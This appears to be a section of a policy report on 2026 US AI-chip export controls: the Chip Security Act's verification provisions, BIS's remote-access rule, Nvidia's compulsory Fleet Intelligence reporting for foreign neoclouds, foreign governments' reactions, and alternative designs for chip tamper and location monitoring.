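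### What the 2026 text would require

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the bill in the House, offered a version on 28 June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names.

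The definition of a mechanism is broad. It includes periodic audits or inventories at the data centre and periodic attestations, which here are a company's formal statements that it can account for all the chips, not signed reports from the chips themselves. An American company or its subsidiary could make such a statement if it keeps continuous control of the chips, and so could another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. The definition also includes "ping-based location verification", the kind of delay-based check that IAPS proposed, and any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip.

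Of the three methods named in the law, only the ping-based check requires a chip to report home, so the Commerce Department could carry out the law with inspections and paperwork alone. It could also vary the requirement by region and company, for example by letting Microsoft certify its own servers in Malaysia but demanding location checks from a little-known Malaysian firm. That would put the burden where diversion is more likely, though Malaysian officials might resent American companies being trusted more than local ones.

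The 2025 text required licence holders to report credible information about diversion or tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a reporting duty, so the Secretary could leave it out, but any such duty would be broader. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This appears to cover missed check-ins, which the 2025 text did not clearly include or exclude.

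The June text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. This clause largely answers the fear that the 2025 text had raised, but it doesn't ban such mechanisms. The Secretary could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, and could choose a kill switch as one of them even though the text doesn't direct it. Another clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. A court might still read the exclusion as a limit on the new powers, since its purpose is plainly to reassure buyers.

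Buyers also have a political reason for caution. Representative Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead, plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The new bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. If anyone other than the owner could withhold the licence, that would be a kill switch. Critics who predicted that tracking would lead to control can now cite Foster's plan.

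| Provision | 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably show diversion, including audits and company statements |
| Telling BIS | Compulsory, on credible information | Optional for the Secretary, but a failed check could trigger it |
| Deadline | 180 days, extended to a year in the July draft | One year, with proposed rules after 270 days |
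| Hardware | Allowed as a way to comply | No direction to require physical changes for location checks |
| Second stage | Study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Study of ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use |

The June text is also looser than the one a House committee approved in March. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March wording, which required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". In June this became "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary would send to Congress within 210 days. A Secretary who disliked location checks could therefore limit what the law required by recommending very little.

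### Untested, or infeasible?

The industry's best-known objection comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 3 March. The association's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The committee adopted its substitute text three weeks later. That text accepts inspections, which nobody considers infeasible, so Neuffer's phrase fits the 2025 bill better than the substitute. But in June NBC News still described the association as strongly opposed.

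It is fair to call ping-based checks "untested" if that means untested at scale and against determined cheats. Researchers have run a rudimentary delay-based check on H100s. This shows that the chip can take part in such a check, but not how often thousands of chips in ordinary data centres would pass, or how well the check would hold up against an owner with a leased private line. Even the small trial on cloud GPUs failed to rule out two false locations.

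The claim that location verification is infeasible is much harder to defend. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification technically feasible, and dismisses calls for more study as a delay tactic. Nvidia's statement is strong evidence that it could build a check, but it doesn't show how well the check would work, and that is a good reason for more study.

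Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology also backed the bill, in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), they argued that it would close important gaps in export controls and make American chipmakers more competitive. One of the six, GeoComply, told NBC News that better location verification would be a straightforward win for American security. These companies know how people fake locations, but they might also sell the services that the law would require, and their letter is no substitute for a trial on AI chips.

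Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia representatives working with him on technical questions had said the company could implement the bill's measures. In Newsroom America's version of his account, they said "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's requests to comment on or confirm his account.

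Foster has an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody else has publicly described the conversations. But his account is believable because it fits Nvidia's earlier statement and the monitoring software the company announced in December 2025. It is less clear what the representatives were agreeing to, because the bill accepts facility inspections and company statements as well as pings. A company could truthfully say it could comply without promising a reliable location check on every GPU. The remark does not necessarily contradict the trade association, which also represents chipmakers whose products may lack Nvidia's attestation features.

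The June text partly avoids the dispute by requiring only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. If ping-based checks did not work, Commerce could use audits instead. The association's remaining objection is that one year is too short to test, write and introduce the rules. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, complains that the deadlines are too long.

### A new way in for attackers

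The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had warned that a flaw in the 2025 bill's mechanism could expose chips in sensitive American systems. The June text reduces this danger because none of its requirements would apply to chips inside the United States, so chipmakers could leave the location software out of domestic systems. But American bases and companies abroad would still have exported chips.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That is true, but the Center's worry also applies to software. Careful design would help, for instance by having the customer's server open the connection to the landmark itself, so that it need not accept messages from unknown senders.

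The bill also includes a disclaimer that it does not direct anyone to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument, since all added software carries some risk. Audits and company statements avoid the problem because they add no code to the server. The objection therefore applies only to the part of the bill that involves software, and it is a reason to keep that software small, open to inspection and unable to change the chip's settings.

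### Millions of chips and a small agency

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also doubts that tracking would work across the world's data centres. Owners can easily fake a location that their own machine reports or that a checker infers from the network's layout. The Center adds that the infrastructure and international coordination for such a system do not exist. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so their chips could not answer a ping.

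None of this rules out the 2026 version, since Commerce could inspect disconnected sites in person and use pings elsewhere. The volume of alarms is a bigger problem. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write the rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031.

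If a million chips had to check in every month and 1% missed their check-in for innocent reasons, BIS could receive 10,000 notices a month, or 1,000 for each new employee. Many of those chips would share a server or a broken network link, so there would be fewer separate incidents. Even so, chipmakers or data-centre operators would have to explain most failures before BIS saw them. The June text allows time for repairs, which would let them do so but would also give a smuggler some time.

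Inspections create fewer false alarms but are slow and easier to prepare for. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner could hide the evidence before an auditor arrived. The Super Micro case makes this a practical worry. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* recounts the allegation that the defendants set out dummy servers and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The bill would let Commerce guard against this by having auditors request a signed report from each server.

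In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, the bill's Senate sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that smugglers' methods of concealment called for more modern ways to catch them. Their argument is reasonable, because a check that catches only some diversion could still be worth having. But since the check can miss diversion, passing it should not end an investigation. The Center gives the example of a server in Singapore that might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. A ping would give the same result for both, and only an audit or the operator's customer records could tell them apart.

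### Sales abroad

Neuffer warned that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center predicted that buyers would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, partly because the mechanisms would use power and processing time. An occasional signed message should reduce a GPU's performance very little, so the worry about trust is more serious. Dataquest's contributor thought a mandate would look like growing US government control over American AI technology.

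Supporters reply that verification could open markets. According to NBC News, some members of Congress were reluctant to allow wider sales abroad because they feared that Chinese-owned subsidiaries would divert the chips. The June text would have the Secretary recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should get more flexible export rules. That exchange would appeal to buyers in countries that struggle to get licences, but the Secretary need not act on the recommendation. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to increase the number of licences that BIS refuses.

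The text would also let the Secretary waive the requirements in order to protect American competitiveness. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips not covered by the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Foreign rivals would already have many of the customers by the time a Secretary could prove all this.

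No one in the public debate has given a full estimate of what the mechanisms would cost chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office did not count requirements attached to export licences as mandates on private companies, because nobody has a right to a licence. The June text would require the Secretary to study those costs, but only after Congress passed the law.

By December, the possible loss of Chinese customers had become a weaker argument against location checks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Another bill in the same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Location checks therefore mostly put at risk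 sales in other countries, whose governments have less reason than Beijing to expect hostile use of the data.

### Who would hold the data

The Center raised concerns about privacy and data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data produced on its territory. As under the 2025 text, the Secretary could keep a central record of exported chips and their current end users, and could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The text does not specify whether the end user of a rented chip is the cloud company or its tenant. If it is the tenant, the US government could learn which foreign companies were renting large amounts of computing power.

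Huizenga's amendment addresses part of this. It would require the Secretary to ask the public how companies should share the information securely, and to propose how the rules could work in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws, which may require certain data to stay inside the country. A local verifier might satisfy such a law by keeping the detailed readings and reporting only that a chip had passed. But, as in 2025, the instruction to prioritise confidentiality covers only the enhanced mechanisms of the second stage, not the first checks or the central record.

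Replacing pings with audits would not necessarily protect customers better. An inspector who walks through a data centre can see its layout, its security and how much equipment it holds, whereas a ping's delay gives only a rough distance from the landmark server. A government that objects to foreign surveillance might well prefer the ping if it trusted whoever ran that server.

### From a unanimous committee to the defence bill

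The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the rewritten bill on 26 March 2026. The U.S. Congress record gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Either way, the bill had strong support from both parties, and the previous week's Super Micro indictment had made it look more urgent. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the US needed confidence that any advanced AI chips it exported would not reach the Chinese military.

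The sponsors then looked for a bill that was certain to pass, and by July they were trying to add three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence policy act every year for more than half a century, and members often attach other measures to it. The three bills were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the ban on Blackwell sales; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China. Because the bills were combined, it is hard to tell how much of Beijing's anger concerned tracking.

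The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add them to the defense bill, Faisal writes. At a hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

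The House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), describes two limits on sales in the text. Commerce would have to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies based in China and several other countries. Total shipments of the relevant chips to mainland China and Macau could not exceed half the volume supplied to customers for use in the United States. These limits suggest that at least part of the export package survived. RIA Novosti does not mention location verification, so it is unclear from its report whether the Chip Security Act also survived, though the leaders' agreement a few days earlier makes that likely.

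## Nvidia makes reporting compulsory for many foreign operators, November and December 2026

The Commerce Department and Nvidia each tightened control over AI chips abroad before Congress had settled on a law. On 19 November 2026, a BIS rule restricting the supply of advanced chips to data centres with large Chinese customers took effect. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional for a year. Several governments have responded to the rule, but none is known to have commented on Nvidia's requirement.

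### Licences for renting as well as shipping

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through a cloud fell outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exemption considerably.

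It creates a rental licence that applies worldwide. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

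Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one.

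A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal open to dispute. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

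The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement does not apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company could therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would need BIS's permission.

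BIS's rule relies on due diligence, in which exporters and data centres investigate who their customers are and who owns them. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention Fleet Intelligence or any other location check. A location check would do little to enforce the rental licence, since it cannot show who is using a chip. It is more relevant to the five-country licence, because an exporter has to persuade BIS that the chips will stay where they are sent.

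### Who has to use Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began making reporting compulsory before BIS published the rule. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers that did not want this status could presumably still decline to register.

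On 30 November, Nvidia went further. It said in a press release titled *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", wherever they are. It described the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

As worded, the requirement leaves out American neoclouds. It also appears to leave out general cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and businesses, universities and government bodies that run GPUs for their own use. Nvidia did not define "neocloud" in the release or say whether "non-US" refers to where a company is headquartered or where it keeps its machines, so the requirement might or might not cover an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia.

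The exclusion of companies that buy chips for their own use matters most for smuggling. A shell company set up to divert chips could avoid the reporting requirement by telling its supplier that it was building a private data centre. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment, which might catch some of these buyers.

| | The BIS rule | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|
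| Who it covers | Suppliers to data centres with large Chinese customers, anywhere; most suppliers of advanced chips to five countries | Neoclouds outside the United States |
| What it concerns | Who owns and uses the computing power, and where chips are sent | The identity and location of each GPU |
| Who checks | BIS, through licence applications | Nvidia's service, and BIS in an audit |
| Start | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing rentals | Not stated |
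| Consequence of refusing | Loss of access to further exports, among other penalties | Not stated |

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That figure shows the service can run on a large scale, but it doesn't measure compliance with the new requirement, because American companies also use the service and Nvidia did not say how many of the GPUs belong to foreign neoclouds. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no total for GPUs in use, so nobody can work out what share the service covers.

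### What operators must prove, and what Nvidia left open

A covered neocloud would have to be able to show a BIS auditor which GPUs it has and where they are. This improves on the optional service, under which a GPU could be missing from the records simply because the customer had declined to enrol. If a neocloud has to enrol every machine, an auditor can compare its inventory with Nvidia's sales records and ask about each missing GPU.

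That comparison works only if the auditor knows when each GPU should have appeared, but Nvidia has announced neither a start date nor a deadline for enrolling new machines. It also has not said whether the requirement applies to GPUs that customers already own, or which generations it covers. The service can check signed firmware reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a neocloud with H100s could comply fully and still send Nvidia no stronger evidence than readings from software on its own servers.

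Nvidia also did not explain what would happen to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News describes the service as now "a condition of buying", which is a natural reading, but Nvidia did not use those words. Nvidia could refuse further sales, withdraw partner status or stop providing support. Any of these would hurt a neocloud that planned to grow, but would hardly affect a smuggler who already had the chips and did not plan to order more.

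The release contains no rule for missed check-ins either. Fleet Intelligence marks a machine that stops reporting as offline and alerts the customer, but Nvidia has not said that its own staff will watch for such gaps, ask for an explanation within a certain time or inform BIS. Without such a procedure, a neocloud could move its servers in January and not have to explain the move until the next audit.

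It is also unclear how much BIS will see between audits. Huang told the Senate three days later that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government to combat smuggling, but he did not say whether this included data from Fleet Intelligence.

### Why Nvidia changed its position

Huang explained the change at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics", that the company now better understood the methods China and others might use to obtain restricted technology, and that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that when the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, questioned him, Huang said that "regretfully"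 he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips.

The statement describes Fleet Intelligence as technology that Nvidia developed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, in December 2025, Nvidia had promoted it as a maintenance tool without mentioning smuggling.

Huang was more guarded about past sales. He wrote that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. That statement covers only Nvidia's beliefs and leaves open whether its customers diverted chips. Senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US government is investigating Megaspeed over the smuggling of GPUs into China. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed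 was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still looking into it.

Compulsory reporting would make that defence harder to use. If a customer's machines appeared in the wrong country, or hundreds of them stopped reporting, Nvidia would have the evidence on its own servers and would have to act on it or explain why it had not.

Huang's account is plausible, but pressure from Washington probably mattered at least as much as a change of mind. On 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule, Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The new reporting requirement came the day before House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors, and three days before the Senate hearing. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act. By introducing its own requirement first, Nvidia could show lawmakers that it was acting while keeping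 control of the software and the terms.

The BIS rule can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia had reportedly imposed its condition on Southeast Asian partners ten days earlier. Nvidia also had less to lose from a hostile reaction by the CAC than in August 2025, because it no longer expected revenue in China.

### The August 2025 post and the loss of consent

David Reber wrote in an August 2025 post that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The new requirement is consistent with that, since the monitoring agent is not secret and can only read a GPU's condition. Disabling the chips of a neocloud that refuses to comply would contradict the post, but Nvidia has not announced any plan to do so.

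Nvidia has dropped Reber's condition that the user should be in control. Reber's answer to the comparison with phone tracking depended on that condition. A foreign neocloud can still stop the agent with a Linux command, but no longer with Nvidia's approval. Nvidia now has to rely on a different defence, that compulsory reporting is acceptable if it is open and cannot stop the chip. Supporters of the Chip Security Act made that argument against Nvidia in 2025.

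A neocloud that signs a contract with Nvidia has legally consented, but how freely depends on its alternatives. Those were shrinking in November, and a company struggling to get chips at all is in a poor position to bargain over a monitoring agent. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported early that month that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. By 26 November, some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). On the same day, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) described a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand,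 Malaysia and Indonesia.

The requirement also applies only to foreign companies, while American neoclouds keep the choice that Reber described. Reber had warned that built-in controls would damage the world's trust in American technology, and the companies that must now report are the customers whose trust he was worried about.

### Governments have answered the rule, not the requirement

**China** objected to the BIS rule within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both complained about damage to trade and supply chains.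 Neither mentioned the fear of tracking and remote shutdown that the CAC had raised with Nvidia in July 2025, and both spoke almost two weeks before Nvidia announced its requirement. They were objecting to losing access to chips, and their statements are little evidence of what Beijing thinks of Fleet Intelligence.

**Malaysia** has been accommodating, though tighter controls put at risk some of the nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment it has attracted since 2021. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later the government was preparing an advisory to data centres about companies on US blacklists, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

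Malaysia may also want to do some of the monitoring itself. On 12 November, before the BIS rule came out, Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was considering its own legislation. This suggests that Malaysian officials accept the case for monitoring how chips are used, and it is not an objection to Nvidia's service. It is unclear whether they would be content for an American company to hold the records.

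Singapore has taken a similar position. A government spokesperson said on 16 November that the country did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government was talking to US officials. It was still studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

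These mild answers are weak evidence that the two governments have no concerns about sovereignty, because a government that depends on Nvidia's chips has good reason to keep its complaints private. BIS also wrote in the rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

No statement on Nvidia's requirement has surfaced from the Gulf states, India or the European Union. The requirement was only a few days old when Huang testified, so their silence does not imply approval. All of them could have neoclouds that it covers, although none of them is on BIS's list of five countries.

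The United Arab Emirates is the oddest case. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would significantly upgrade the export status of the country, which it called a major defence partner. But a neocloud in Abu Dhabi still counts as "non-US", just as one in Johor does, and Nvidia announced no exception for partners that the US government trusts. The Emirati government would have some grounds for seeing the requirement as a snub.

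CSIS and Dataquest's contributor raised broader worries about dependence on American technology, but they were predicting how customers might feel, not reporting any government's position. Neither was discussing the requirement Nvidia announced in November.

### An industry that wants its licences

The clearest reaction to the requirement itself comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approved for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He complained instead about the BIS rule. He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

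Rudometkin sells servers and would not necessarily have to report to Nvidia himself, so he may find the burden easier to accept than a neocloud would. Still, one would expect a similar answer from a buyer whose order depends on a licence, as many orders from Malaysia have since 19 November. BIS has not promised to treat applicants that use Fleet Intelligence more favourably. If it doesn't, operators will have taken on the reporting without the faster approvals that made Rudometkin willing to accept it.

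## What tamper monitoring the objections leave possible

Under Nvidia's new requirement, foreign neoclouds' reports go to one American company. Reports could instead stay with the owner, go to an agency in the country where the chips are, or be stored in a log that an inspector comes to read. These arrangements avoid different objections, and they differ in how much an outsider can infer when a chip stops reporting.

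### Seven designs and five objections

Five objections have come up repeatedly. Owners resent reporting that they did not agree to, distrust functions that they cannot examine, and fear that someone far away could control their chips. Governments dislike information about domestic data centres leaving the country. A practical objection is that some sites have no internet connection, so their chips can't report to anyone outside.

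The table shows whether each objection applies to seven possible designs.

| Design | No consent | Secrecy | Remote control | Data leaves the country | No internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the owner only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Optional reports to the maker | No | Partly | No | Yes, if the owner joins | Yes |
| Compulsory reports to the maker | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
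| Verifier in the host country | Yes for owners, no for the government | Partly | No | Only summaries | Partly |
| Jointly run verifier with open code | Yes for owners, no for the governments | No | No | Only agreed results | Partly |
| Signed logs read at inspections | Partly | Partly | No | Only inspectors' findings | No |
| Chip that stops without check-ins | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

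The secrecy column covers only the reporting system. None of these designs can satisfy a government that suspects the GPU itself contains hidden circuits, as the CAC suspected of the H20.

Tamper monitoring that reports to the chips' owner and no one else is the only kind that avoids all five objections, and owners can already set it up. Nvidia's published agent can serve its readings to a customer's own monitoring tools through a local web interface, so an attentive owner could notice a missing server within minutes. A regulator would see the readings only if the owner shared them, which a smuggler would not do.

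When reports go to the maker, making them compulsory removes the owner's consent but makes a missed check-in a useful signal, because the owner can't hide that a chip has stopped reporting, even if they can hide why. Nvidia could still ignore the missed check-in, and it has a commercial reason to assume the best of a customer who buys thousands of GPUs. Sending BIS a copy of every alarm would remove that discretion but give foreign governments more reason to object.

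### A verifier in the host country

A Malaysian agency could run the verifier for every AI chip in Malaysia, keep the detailed readings in the country, and tell BIS only how many chips had passed, failed or stopped reporting.

Nvidia already offers something close to this for single organisations. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a verifier that customers run on their own premises. It keeps copies of Nvidia's lists of expected firmware values and its records of which certificates are still valid. Nvidia recommends it for places with strict data-sovereignty rules or no internet connection, and requires customers to sign an agreement first. A national agency would be an unusual customer, but the technical work would be much the same.

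The agency would still depend on Nvidia for the expected values and certificate status. Even Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, gets both from Nvidia when it checks Nvidia GPUs locally. A host-country verifier therefore keeps the results in the country but gives the host no say over what counts as a normal chip. If Nvidia revoked certificates or stopped supplying new expected values, chips in Malaysia would start to fail their checks, though they would keep running.

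Location checks would be easier to bring under local control. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that each landmark server would cost roughly $25,000 a year, so five would cost a country about $125,000 a year. It also notes that the demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service.

The main weakness is that the host government could suppress an alarm. It might want to protect a large investor, or fear that BIS would respond to bad results by restricting the whole country. BIS could guard against false passes by choosing the nonces itself and asking for the chips' signed replies, which the host government could not forge. But those replies identify each chip, so this would give up some of the privacy the local verifier was meant to provide. Checking only a small random sample would be a reasonable compromise.

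The arrangement also assumes that the host wants to stop diversion. That is plausible for Malaysia, which was considering its own monitoring law in November, but would be a poor assumption about a government that wanted the smuggled chips for itself.

### A verifier that several states run together

Rival governments are unlikely to trust equipment that only one of them designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, suggests that the governments use the same monitoring devices everywhere, keep the design as simple as possible, publish it and vet it together. Each side could scan the devices, take a random few apart and oversee their manufacture. The monitored side could also limit what the devices send, or keep them off the internet. That would prevent the other side from sabotaging many of them with a single message.

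Publishing the design also makes it easier to test. One expert told Baker and co-authors about a hardware security lab that did "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are much easier to study.

Nvidia's GPUs are not open in this way, so some researchers propose adding a separate part that is. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can check and sign claims about the chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the makers of this processor could publish its design without revealing trade secrets. Each state that watched the devices being made could also publish its own list of the devices' public keys, and outsiders could compare the lists. The verifier would then not have to trust Nvidia about which devices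 were genuine.

A joint system could also share control of location checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips accept landmarks run by several states. A chip could also hide its position within the permitted region by delaying its replies until the measurement only just proved that it was in that region.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to monitor a data centre without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Taps on every cable that carries information into or out of the data centre would record hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which would go to a facility that checks it without exposing it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.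 The method is designed to detect undeclared computing, so it is better suited to catching a data centre that breaks an AI agreement than to detecting that a rack of servers has gone missing.

If every partner received the results directly, no single government could suppress an alarm. The partners might still argue for weeks about what the alarm meant, and building the system would take much longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years for delay-based location tracking alone, while Avellar and Grunewald think a version for export controls could be ready in about a year. A verifier backed by several governments would probably take two to four years or more, since the governments would have to negotiate the design first.

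Governments that reject chip monitoring may later face more intrusive measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states might do if they wanted to restrain AI but did not trust the monitoring. They could reveal every workload on their chips or, as a last resort, power the chips down and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. To a government worried about sovereignty, a shared verifier looks less intrusive than either option.

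### Signed logs for inspectors

Chips at a site with no internet connection can still sign a report every day and store it locally, so an inspector could read months of reports in one visit. American export rules offer a partial precedent. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires data centres in one of its authorisation schemes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Signed reports would let an inspector check such an inventory against evidence that the operator could not simply type in.

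It is hard to prove when a chip at an isolated site signed each report, because there is no remote verifier to send it a fresh nonce. An operator could have a chip sign a hundred "daily" reports in one afternoon and then ship it to China. To prevent this, the inspector could leave behind a sealed device that issued nonces on schedule. A clock that the owner could not change would also work, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a reliable one in its wish list for the guarantee processor. If each report also contained a hash of the previous one, the inspector could see whether someone had deleted any.

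The chips could also verify one another's presence without an outside connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a check that would let an operator show that all the devices bought for a data centre are connected to each other there, which would be good evidence that none had gone elsewhere.

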